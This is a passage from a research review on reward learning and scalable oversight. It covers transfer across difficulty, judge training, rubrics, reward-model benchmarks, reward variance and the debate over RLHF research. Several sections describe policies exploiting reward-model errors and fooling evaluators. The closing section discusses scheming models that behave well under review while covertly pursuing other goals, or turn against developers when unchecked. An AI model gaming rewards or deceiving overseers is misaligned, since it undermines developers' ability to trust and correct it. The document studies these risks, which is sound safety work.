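| Iterative DPO on all problems, with the reward model | 118 | 28 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that the best policies solved 34% of all problems, more than an earlier system trained on every level. But nearly all the improvement over imitation was on easy problems, with only three more hard ones solved. Adding hard problems to training made no clear difference with PPO and worsened results with iterative DPO. The team also chose when to stop training by testing on problems from all five levels, using known answers that a developer would not have for tasks beyond human ability.

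Later studies reported less encouraging results for models that solve problems. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) rated the difficulty of questions by how well thousands of language models had answered them. They split each of six datasets into ten levels and trained models on one level at a time. Transfer was best to neighbouring levels and weakened with distance, and sometimes a model did worse than it had before this training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on easier problems also failed to carry over to harder ones.

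Neither result refutes the claim that reward models transfer better than policies. But Kordi and colleagues found that human ratings of difficulty mostly had little relation to difficulty for models. A set of problems that people can judge easily may therefore leave out much of what a reward model needs to learn.

### Judges trained on questions with known verdicts

Another approach trains the judge with a verifiable reward, then uses it on open-ended tasks. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang et al., 2025) built 22,000 pairs of responses in which one was worse by construction. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response had the wrong final answer. For 17,000 ordinary requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, so its response did not fit the original.

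The judge reasoned in writing and then picked one of two responses. It was rewarded for a correct choice. In one version, it was rewarded only if it chose correctly with the responses in both orders, because AI judges often favour a response for its position. No person labelled the pairs.

The table shows the judges' accuracy on two parts of a public benchmark. One uses people's preferences between chatbots, and the other uses questions with checkable answers.

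| Judge | Human preferences | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| The same model after J1 training | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| The same model after J1 training | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 68.0% | 76.5% |

The smaller judge improved by about the same amount on both parts. The larger one gained 7.2 points on checkable answers but only 0.4 on human preferences. People disagree about chatbot responses, so there may have been little room to improve on preferences, but these figures are weak evidence of transfer in a strong model. Whitehouse and colleagues report better results elsewhere. For example, the larger judge's score rose from 52.2% to 69.3% on judging whether a response meets several explicit requirements at once, though this is close to what the altered requests had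 trained it to detect.

The word "verifiable" can also mislead here. Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges to predict a score $s$ between 0 and 9, with the reward

$$1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

for a predicted score $\hat s$. A program can compute this exactly, but $s$ was the opinion of a larger AI judge. The reward therefore measured agreement with that judge, and policies later exploited mistakes that both judges made. *OpenReward* (2025) tries to give the judge more evidence, by using a verifiable reward to train a reward model that consults tools when it assesses long answers.

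### Rubrics

When no program can judge an answer, a rubric breaks the judgement into smaller ones. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, used language models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a common mistake 0.9. An AI judge assessed the policy's answers against these criteria.

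Adding up the weights can give most of the credit to an answer that fails an essential criterion. Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is to advise calling an ambulance. An answer that meets only the other three scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 66%. The team got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating.

One experiment trained policies on medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark and tested them on others, using criteria written by physicians.

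| Source of training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric helped even without a reference answer, perhaps because the judge could check for specific things instead of forming a general impression. A reference answer alone helped about as much, and the two together worked best. So part of the benefit came from already having a good answer to the question, as with an answer key in mathematics.

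HealthBench favoured the method, since both used rubrics. In the main HealthBench comparison, GPT-4o mini also both supplied the training rewards and graded the test, so a policy that had learned to produce answers that this model rated highly would have scored well. Science questions with known answers provide a more independent test, and on those the method improved on overall ratings by at most 7% in relative terms.

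Rubrics can also improve training on checkable tasks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one project in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning that reached the right answer.

### Expensive checks and impossible ones

People call a task uncheckable either because checking it is impractical or because no check exists, and the two cases need different remedies. For example, a laboratory experiment can show whether suppressing one gene in a line of liver cells changes the activity of another, but it can't be run thousands of times a day during training. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) study this kind of question in *DC-W2S*. They also want to check the reasoning, because a model can guess the result and invent the mechanism. They considered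 experts too expensive for labeling 351,000 chains of reasoning, so they combined the verdicts of several imperfect automatic judges.

More labour, money or time can solve a problem of this kind. Suppose a training run scores 100,000 outputs and an expert needs two hours to check one. Checking them all would take about 100 years of full-time work, but checking 1% would take about one year. Developers can train a reward model on some of the checked outputs and use the rest to measure its errors. They can also use results that arrive slowly. A five-year drug trial ends too late to reward the policy that proposed the drug, but developers can use its result to correct the next reward model.

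For other tasks, no available observation settles which output is better, so there is nothing to buy or wait for.

| Question | What would settle it | Do more time and labour help? |
|---|---|---|
| Does suppressing this gene affect that one? | An experiment | Yes |
| Is this 300-page proof correct? | Months of expert reading, or a formal version | Yes |
| Does this large program have a security hole? | Finding one shows that it does | Partly, since a failed search proves little |
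| Would another policy have prevented last year's recession? | Nothing, because the year happened only once | They improve the arguments but can't settle it |
| Which of these two novels is better? | Nothing, unless readers first agree on a standard | No |

The line between questions that are hard to check and those that are impossible to check can move. A new instrument may make something observable, and if a user states what they want from a novel, a reader can check part of whether it is good. Some questions that seem only hard to check are impossible to check in practice, such as whether a system would behave safely in an emergency that nobody dares to stage.

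The evidence on transfer comes almost entirely from tasks that someone could check. Hase and colleagues needed correct answers to grade the hard questions, and they warn that their findings may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. If checks are possible but expensive, a developer can pay for a sample of them to test whether a reward model has transferred. When no check exists, a reward model that has transferred well may give the same scores as one that has only learned to reward convincing answers, and the developer has no checked sample with which to distinguish them.

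## Which reward-learning problems can be studied with today's evaluators

Researchers can work on many open problems in reward learning using tasks that their existing evaluators can check.

Two questions help identify which problems can be studied with today's evaluators. The first is whether researchers could get the result on a task with known correct answers, using an evaluator they have deliberately weakened. The second is whether there is reason to expect the same result with real evaluators on tasks that lack an answer key. Sandwiching and the weak-to-strong experiments both follow this design.

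Results obtained with a weakened evaluator can fail to carry over to human evaluators for two main reasons. The method may use the correct answers in a way that is easy to overlook, such as to decide when to stop training. The weakened evaluator may also make mistakes unlike a person's, since a small model's errors may be harder to imitate.

### Estimating a reward model's uncertainty

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score without showing how much data supports it. Suppose seven out of ten evaluators prefer answer A to answer B. The estimated gap between the scores is 0.85, with a standard error of 0.69. If 700 out of 1,000 prefer A, the gap is the same but the standard error is 0.07. More labels could easily reverse the ranking after ten votes, but after 1,000 they would mostly confirm that evaluators disagree.

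*RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating the uncertainty that comes from limited data and ranks them by accuracy and calibration. When a well-calibrated reward model gives a response a 70% chance of winning a comparison, that response wins about 70% of the time.

Ignoring uncertainty can be especially harmful in GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within a group of answers. If a reward model's scores for eight equally good answers vary by chance between 0.50 and 0.52, the division makes these differences influence the policy as much as if the same pattern of scores had ranged from 0 to 1.

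*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes giving each reward-model score an error range and reweighting the GRPO signal by the uncertainty. The method sets the ranges by conformal prediction, which in its simplest form measures the reward model's errors on labelled examples held out of training and chooses a range wide enough to cover, say, 90% of them. The paper reports better calibration and less exploitation of the reward model on three preference datasets.

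Researchers can use today's evaluators to test methods that estimate an error range for a reward model's predictions. They withhold some of the evaluator's labels and check the predictions against them. But because the labels come from the evaluator, the error range doesn't cover the evaluator's own consistent mistakes. It may also be too narrow for the unfamiliar answers that the policy produces during training.

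### When to ask an expert

A developer who can obtain only a few expert judgements has to decide when to collect them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested a procedure that alternates between training and collecting these judgements.

One study trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. Stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, acted as the expert, writing detailed feedback and giving a score. The reward model, a second copy of the small model, graded the policy's outputs.

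In one version, the policy trains against this grader for 50 steps, and the expert then scores about 100 outputs. If the expert's average score has dropped by more than one standard deviation, training stops. The expert then gives feedback on fresh outputs, which the team uses to rewrite the grader's instructions before training resumes. Ye and Benton found overoptimization difficult to reverse, so frequent checks matter.

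In another version, they finetuned the grader on the expert's written feedback. These graders were harder to exploit, so the team updated them at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps.

The table gives each method's improvement as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 judgements.

| Source of reward | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
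|---|---|---|
| Grader without updates, stopped at the best point | 8% | 39% |
| Grader with rewritten instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader finetuned on written feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the instructions did not help Haiku, which was already a fairly good grader. The written feedback was important in finetuning. When Ye and Benton trained a grader on the same amount of data but with only the expert's scores, the policy began to exploit the grader within 200 steps of every update.

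They also tried to choose the most informative outputs for the expert to judge. Outputs on which the grader's own scores varied most were no better than random ones for rewriting the instructions, nor were outputs on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. Each set of instructions drew on only five to ten examples, so this is weak evidence against choosing examples by uncertainty in general.

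The experiment fits the first part of the test because the stronger model's scores serve as the ground truth. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a language model probably judges more uniformly than a group of people. Still, the procedure should work for its intended use, tasks that experts can judge well but slowly. It would not help if the policy had learned to fool the expert, because the expert's scores would keep rising and training would never stop.

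### Benchmarks for reward models

With a good benchmark, developers could tell which reward model to use before paying for a training run. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a simple format in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model should score the better answer higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

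*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that earlier tests had not included. In five of its six parts, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model scores all of them above the wrong ones without strongly favouring any one right answer. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

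To establish the right answers, the team used a program to check whether an answer followed an instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". For mathematics, the team took a majority vote among model answers and then checked every item by hand. For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree on a verdict, and people checked only some of the items. A reward model that noticed an error both judges had missed would lose a point, so this part of the benchmark can't reliably rank reward models that are better than its judges.

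Malik and colleagues then had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven existing tests. Their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks.

The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, with averages near 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model.

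These studies can largely be done with today's evaluators, because researchers can measure both the reward model and the trained policy on tasks with known answers. Researchers have to measure the relation between the two again for each new kind of policy. Malik and colleagues also reported each policy at its best point in training, so their results don't show which reward models a policy would exploit later in training.

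### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the distance between the scores matters too. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the answers the policy currently gives to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

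Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C equally often, where A is the best answer and C the worst. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each answer, the gradient on A's number is A's probability times its lead over the average score. This is $\tfrac13 \times 0.4 \approx 0.13$ with the first reward model and $\tfrac13 \times 0.01 \approx 0.003$ with the second, so training starts 40 times more slowly with the second.

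Multiplying the second model's scores by 40 would solve the problem here, and researchers usually put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But a reward model may score gibberish far below sensible answers while giving the sensible answers nearly equal scores. If the policy never writes gibberish, the variance of its scores stays low even on a common scale. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which can enlarge the small differences that remain but also enlarges any noise in them.

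Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. They also prove, for the simple kind of policy above, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost entirely inaccurate one can be fast. The inaccurate one gives a very high score to one excellent answer and ranks nearly all the others wrongly.

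The main experiment used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. It included five reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. It also included a version of ArmoRM with the same ranking but smaller gaps between scores. The table shows three of the five trained models, along with ArmoRM and its modified version, which are both perfectly accurate.

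| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

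The version with smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Some of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM directly did for the first few passes through the data. This advantage can disappear with longer training, because the policy starts to exploit the reward models' errors.

After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a few reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is not a general rule.

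The mathematical result applies to any evaluator because it doesn't depend on the source of the scores. A developer can also measure reward variance without correct labels by scoring a sample of the policy's answers. But when the evaluator is inaccurate, high variance can also speed up training in the wrong direction. In another experiment, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and policies trained with it gained the most on its own score, but it didn't produce the best policies because it was inaccurate.

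Ye and Benton derive a quantity that combines speed and direction. For a small training step, the change in the expert's average score is roughly proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{grader}}\big],$$

where $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score and $A_{\text{grader}}$ is how far the grader's score is above its average for that prompt. The product is large when the grader agrees with the expert and clearly separates the policy's answers. In practice, they tracked the correlation between the two sets of scores. It took around 1,000 expert judgements to measure cleanly, and the expert's scores sometimes fell even while it was positive.

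### Telling values from mistakes

If developers knew which of an evaluator's judgements were mistakes, they could correct for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone doesn't reveal which judgements are mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$.

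Consider a labeler who always prefers an answer with an invented statistic to a plain, correct one. At least four explanations fit.

| What the labeler wants | How the labeler chooses | What training should favour |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Mistakes invented statistics for evidence | The plain answer |
| Answers with statistics, true or false | Always picks the preferred answer | The invented statistic |
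| Answers without statistics | Always picks the less preferred answer | The plain answer |
| Nothing in particular | Picks answers with statistics out of habit | Neither |

The explanations all predict the same choices, so further comparisons of this kind can't show which is correct. More generally, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could produce that behaviour regardless of the reward function.

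Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. The last three explanations require little more than a description of the behaviour, while the first also requires details of the bias, such as which statistics impress the labeler and how much. Reversing both the wants and the way of choosing gives an explanation about as short as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments that the sensible explanation is longer, and they call this claim a conjecture.

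Developers therefore need what the paper calls normative assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which can't be learned from observation alone. For example, a developer might assume that a labeler with a week and the source documents judges better than the same labeler with three minutes. If the labeler changed their mind after a week, the developer would then count the change as a corrected mistake. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them. A language model could learn these shared assumptions from text, but a developer who relies on them is still assuming that people are broadly right about themselves.

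### What comparisons can identify

Identifiability theory studies what unlimited amounts of a given kind of data would reveal. Bradley–Terry comparisons reveal only the differences between scores, which is harmless because the trained policy also depends only on those differences.

If the evaluator chooses more or less consistently than the formula assumes, the developer can recover $k\,r(x,y)$ from the data, for some unknown positive $k$. The ranking is still correct, and the developer can compensate for the scale by adjusting the penalty $\beta$. But if the evaluator has a bias $b(x,y)$, the developer can recover only the sum $r(x,y)+b(x,y)$. A true reward gap of 1 between two responses, shifted by a bias of −2, leads to the same choices as a true gap of −1 with no bias. Separating the reward from the bias requires information about the bias from another source.

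### Modelling what the evaluator believed

An evaluator's beliefs are one possible source of that information. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. If developers know the evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the evaluator's approval as evidence that grasping is good, instead of rewarding a hand that hovers in front of the ball.

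In their model, the evaluator's rating of an output $o$ is a sum over features,

$$G(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R(\omega),$$

where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the evaluator believes feature $\omega$ is present and $R(\omega)$ is how much the evaluator values it. If developers know the beliefs and have enough ratings, they can solve for the values.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented ratings, an evaluator rates a working program 2 without noticing its security hole, and rates another working program −3 after noticing a similar hole. The first rating shows that a working program is worth 2, so the second shows that a security hole is worth −5. The first program should therefore have received −3.

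Without the second program, developers couldn't tell from the ratings whether the evaluator considers security holes good or bad. The evaluator doesn't have to notice every hole for the inference to be correct, but holes have to affect the evaluator's beliefs somewhere in the data, unless developers have prior knowledge of their value. The correction also requires something other than the evaluator to detect the hole in the first program.

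Lang and Forré suggest using a large pretrained model to represent both the true features and the evaluator's beliefs. Developers would not have to list the evaluator's features if a linear transformation of the model's internal representation could produce them and match the evaluator's beliefs. The proposal is preliminary and theoretical. They note that the model must be capable enough to represent the features that matter. For example, a model could not represent whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true unless it could work that out.

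This problem partly passes the test. Researchers could plant security holes in programs, record which ones evaluators notice, and check whether a belief model recovers the correct ratings. Success would show that the method corrects rating errors caused by the planted holes. This result would carry over to unknown errors only if they resemble those errors and the pretrained model can detect what the evaluators miss.

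### Where nobody can produce the answer

Suppose a reward model gives a high score to a strategy for preventing a war, and no expert can tell whether the strategy would work. Researchers can test the training method on easier questions with a weakened evaluator, but success on those questions doesn't show that the strategy's score is correct.

One reward model might learn what is true, while another learns what the best experts would conclude. The two differ only on questions where those experts are wrong or have no answer, and researchers have no answer key for those questions. A later discovery or a formal proof could supply one, but until then this problem fails the first part of the test.

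| Problem | Can researchers study it with known answers and a weakened evaluator? | Does the result carry over? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a reward model's uncertainty | Yes, by withholding labels | Yes for gaps in the data, no for the evaluator's consistent mistakes | Largely passes |
| Deciding when to ask for feedback | Yes, with a stronger model as the expert | Yes, where an expert can still judge the work | Largely passes |
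| Predicting the trained policy from a benchmark | Yes, on tasks with answer keys | Partly, since the relation changes with the policy | Largely passes |
| Explaining why accurate reward models train slowly | Yes, with any chosen ground truth | Yes, because the mathematics doesn't depend on the evaluator | Passes |
| Modelling the evaluator's errors | Yes, with planted errors | Only under assumptions about what counts as an error | Passes in part |
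| Confirming a reward model where nobody can produce the answer | No | There is no result to carry over | Fails |

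## Whether reward-learning research should wait for scalable oversight

Researchers can already study most of the open problems in reward learning, but they disagree about whether to do so before scalable oversight works. Some want better evaluation first, while others want to work on both at once or treat them as a single problem. Some critics of RLHF research argue that much of it mainly helps companies sell products, and others argue that even a perfect reward would not settle which goals a trained policy pursues.

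### The case for better evaluation first

A reward model learns its evaluator's consistent mistakes, and the policy then learns to exploit them. On this view, a better way of learning from flawed judgements only reproduces the flaws more faithfully. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes a broader version of this objection from the researcher Charlie Steiner, that RLHF, iterated amplification and debate all reward claims that people find convincing, whether or not the claims are true.

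*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), applies the argument to alignment research itself. It focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another model is safe. People's approval of an answer doesn't show that it is right, so training on their approval is not enough.

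A developer could instead train a model on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. In one example, a model learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design a new test that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model learns to predict the results of bad tests. The developer also can't tell whether the skill has carried over without some way to judge the new test. Methods that rely on generalization therefore still need better evaluation to confirm that they work, unless someone develops a theory good enough to predict the outcome.

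Bowkis and colleagues recommend research on both generalization and scalable oversight, and they don't conclude that other work should stop. They doubt that existing oversight methods are ready. Breaking a hard judgement into parts may leave parts on which experts still disagree, and most methods assume that recombining the parts is simple. Waiting for scalable oversight could therefore take a long time.

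Waiting may also delay scalable oversight itself. Recursive reward modeling, one approach to scalable oversight, uses reward models to train the agents that help humans evaluate, so it depends on progress in reward learning.

### The case for working on both at once

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defends the research he did between 2017 and 2020. He says he already expected simple RLHF to run into trouble because the consequences of actions are hard to judge, and he wanted to develop fixes such as amplification. But by his account, most machine-learning researchers thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in problems it might cause later. Amplification and debate also needed the same ingredients as RLHF, above all a way to learn a reward from an expensive evaluator.

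Christiano argues that building a simple method also shows which of its predicted failures are real, makes the remaining problems easier to explain to other researchers, and gives people practice with complicated training. Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment supports his argument, because they needed ordinary RLHF to measure how much it misleads human judges.

In the 2021 essay that introduced sandwiching, Ajeya Cotra made the related argument that researchers could practise working with a weak evaluator while experts could still check the results.

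The two lines of work have in fact developed side by side.

| Year | Learning from judgements | Improving the evaluator or coping with a weak one |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | Christiano describes informed oversight |
| 2017 | RLHF on Atari games and simulated robots | |
| 2018 | | Proposals for debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling |
| 2019 | OpenAI completes its first RLHF project with language models | |
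| 2021 | | Sandwiching; summaries of whole books |
| 2022 | InstructGPT, constitutional AI and ChatGPT | Non-experts answer hard questions with a chat assistant |
| 2023 | | Weak-to-strong generalization; debates before human judges |
| 2025–2026 | Wide use of automatic checks as rewards | Training against a judge assisted by a critic |

The main oversight proposals came before RLHF worked on language models, but most of the experiments came years later. Hase's lecture *Scalable Reward Learning* lists debate as a 2018 proposal, followed by experiments from 2023 and 2024.

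In the comments on his essay, Christiano concedes that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and started working on later models. He had expected interesting results from debate and task decomposition with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. This delay is some reason not to start early, since researchers could have waited for larger models and worked on something better suited to small ones in the meantime. But the methods that came too early were forms of oversight, so his concession is also a reason to doubt that oversight should have come first. His concession carries less weight in 2026, when models are capable enough to serve as critics and judges.

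### Where the next improvement would help most

Whether to improve the evaluator or the reward model depends partly on how their errors combine. Suppose the evaluator's quality is 0.7 and the reward model's fidelity to the evaluator is 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The 0.7 should reflect only the evaluator's consistent mistakes, not its random ones. The table shows how the final reward's quality changes when one of the two improves by 0.1.

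| How the two combine | Now | Better evaluator | More faithful reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| They multiply | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| The weaker one alone decides | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

If evaluator quality and reward-model fidelity multiply, improving the evaluator adds 0.09 to the result and improving the reward model adds 0.07. Work on the reward model is then the better choice if it takes less than about 78% of the resources that work on the evaluator would. But with this evaluator, even a perfectly faithful reward model can't raise the result above 0.70. If the result depends only on the weaker of the two, improving the reward model doesn't help until the evaluator's quality passes 0.9.

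With weak-to-strong generalization, the reward model could instead correct some of the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator's quality is 0.7 and the reward model corrects 10% of the mistakes without adding any, the quality of the reward is $0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.73$. Raising the evaluator's quality to 0.8 increases this to 0.82, while raising the correction rate to 20% increases it only to 0.76. Raising the correction rate would improve the reward more than an equal increase in the evaluator's quality only if the reward model already corrected over 70% of the mistakes.

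An experiment could distinguish these cases by varying evaluator quality and reward-model fidelity on a task with known answers. Researchers would train a policy against each combination of evaluator and reward model, then score the policies with the answer key. If the effects of quality and fidelity multiply, a more faithful reward model should help with every evaluator, and most with the best one. If the weaker component limits the policy, a more faithful reward model should help only when the evaluator is the better of the two. If reward models correct the evaluator's mistakes, some policies should do better than the evaluator's own judgements would allow.

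Earlier experiments mostly varied one part at a time. Gao and colleagues varied only the reward model, and Kenton and colleagues varied only the help given to the judge. Liu and colleagues varied the reward model under a fallible evaluator, and their results fit neither row of the table, because policies trained on the more faithful reward models also fooled the evaluator. A combined experiment would need runs long enough to show this, because a more faithful reward model may help at first and do harm later.

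### Treating oversight and generalization as one problem

*Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) argues that researchers should stop treating scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as separate fields. Both aim to train models well on work that people have trouble judging, so the paper recommends combining them freely and comparing any method that uses only one with methods that use the other.

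In one of their combinations, a person asks a model to criticise two responses, compares them, and records a choice and a level of confidence. The reward model trains either on only the confident choices or on all of them, with an extra term that encourages confident predictions. Training on only the confident choices would still let through people's confident mistakes, which were fairly common in the sandwiching experiment with exam questions.

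In another combination, a person splits a task into parts and gives them to a language model. A stronger model learns to imitate the pair, but the researchers add random errors to its training labels. They hope this will discourage it from copying all of the pair's mistakes.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also suggest choosing training tasks by subject instead of difficulty. For example, designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as alignment research, but people have more practice judging such protocols. A model trained on cryptography would have to transfer its skill to another subject of similar difficulty, which they guess is easier than transferring from easy problems to hard ones. This is only an intuition, and reward models have transferred poorly even between datasets of everyday preferences.

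They say the fields had stayed apart partly because researchers lacked suitable weak models. OpenAI's weak supervisors were comparable to GPT-2, which could not follow instructions well enough to take part in a debate or answer questions about its critique. The models that could do so in 2023 were too close in ability to the strongest ones to leave a large gap to study. More capable small models have since made joint experiments easier.

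A later essay, *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, objects to describing the two as alternative kinds of method. It treats the weak-to-strong experiment as a model of the oversight problem, with a small language model standing in for a person, so researchers could use it to test any oversight method. The disagreement is partly about words, since both views support testing the methods on the same tasks.

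*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (Leike, 2023) lists ways to combine the two methods. In the most direct, people compare outputs with AI assistance, and developers use weak-to-strong methods to train a strong reward model on those comparisons. Developers could also train a policy with scalable oversight first and then apply weak-to-strong training to it. Or they could train with one method and use the other to check the result.

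Leike also gives a rough estimate of how much each method has to contribute. His target, which he calls a guess with sizeable error bars, is models up to about four orders of magnitude of pretraining compute beyond human level. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover one order of magnitude, and the fact that judging is easier than producing might cover one or two more, which leaves one or two for scalable oversight or other techniques. The estimate for judging has some basis in OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, where the gap between what hired workers could write and what they could evaluate corresponded to a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute. However, those experiments used everyday requests from 2022, which may be a poor guide to research.

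He is more cautious about relying on generalization that nobody can check, which he calls a "leap of faith". He would rather use weak-to-strong training as a check, or to reduce the number of human labels that oversight needs.

### Better products and hidden problems

One objection to RLHF research is that it makes AI systems more profitable and so speeds up the development of dangerous ones. Christiano replied in early 2023 that RLHF mattered little to revenue at that point, that training on good written examples worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed the method anyway.

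Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He considered RLHF almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had an effect comparable to $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano thought the chat format, easy public access, and the public's surprise at progress that had already happened mattered more. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka guessed closer to 8 to 16.

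Habryka later pointed to an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he judged commercially unusable. This is weak evidence because the claim that Microsoft trained it without RLHF is an outside observer's guess. Lambert found that companies now regard human preference data as a major advantage. This better supports Habryka's view that RLHF is commercially valuable, but it doesn't show that companies would have failed to develop RLHF without safety researchers.

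A related objection is that RLHF hides problems by removing behaviour that looks bad and leaving behaviour that only looks good, so developers may feel safer than they are. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or against a deliberately weak evaluator and then check the results with a stronger one. Both are useful for research, but a company that ships a model after ordinary RLHF may do neither.

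Christiano doesn't think all RLHF research is worthwhile. He wants each project to address a real failure, such as the difficulty of getting correct answers in fields where people can't easily judge them and no later result will show whether they were right. Helping a policy learn faster to score well with a reliable evaluator mostly improves the product, whereas measuring what happens when the evaluator is wrong bears directly on whether the evaluator has to be stronger than the policy. Some research does both, such as Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance, which helps developers train faster and shows how an inaccurate reward can speed up training in the wrong direction.

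### An accurate reward and the goal it produces

Even if every reward during training were correct, the policy might learn the wrong goal. Suppose one policy aims to write correct programs and another aims to write programs that pass review. While a perfect reviewer checks every program, both policies write the same programs and earn the same rewards, so training does not favour either. They may behave differently once they work without review.

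The most serious version of this is scheming, in which a policy behaves well during training or testing to covertly pursue another goal. Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore propose a separate test for it, in which a red team trains copies of the model to undermine an oversight method and a blue team has to show that the method still works with those copies. They find it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on a scheming model. Leike similarly worries that a superhuman model would probably recognise when nobody can check its work, which would be a natural moment for it to turn against its developers.

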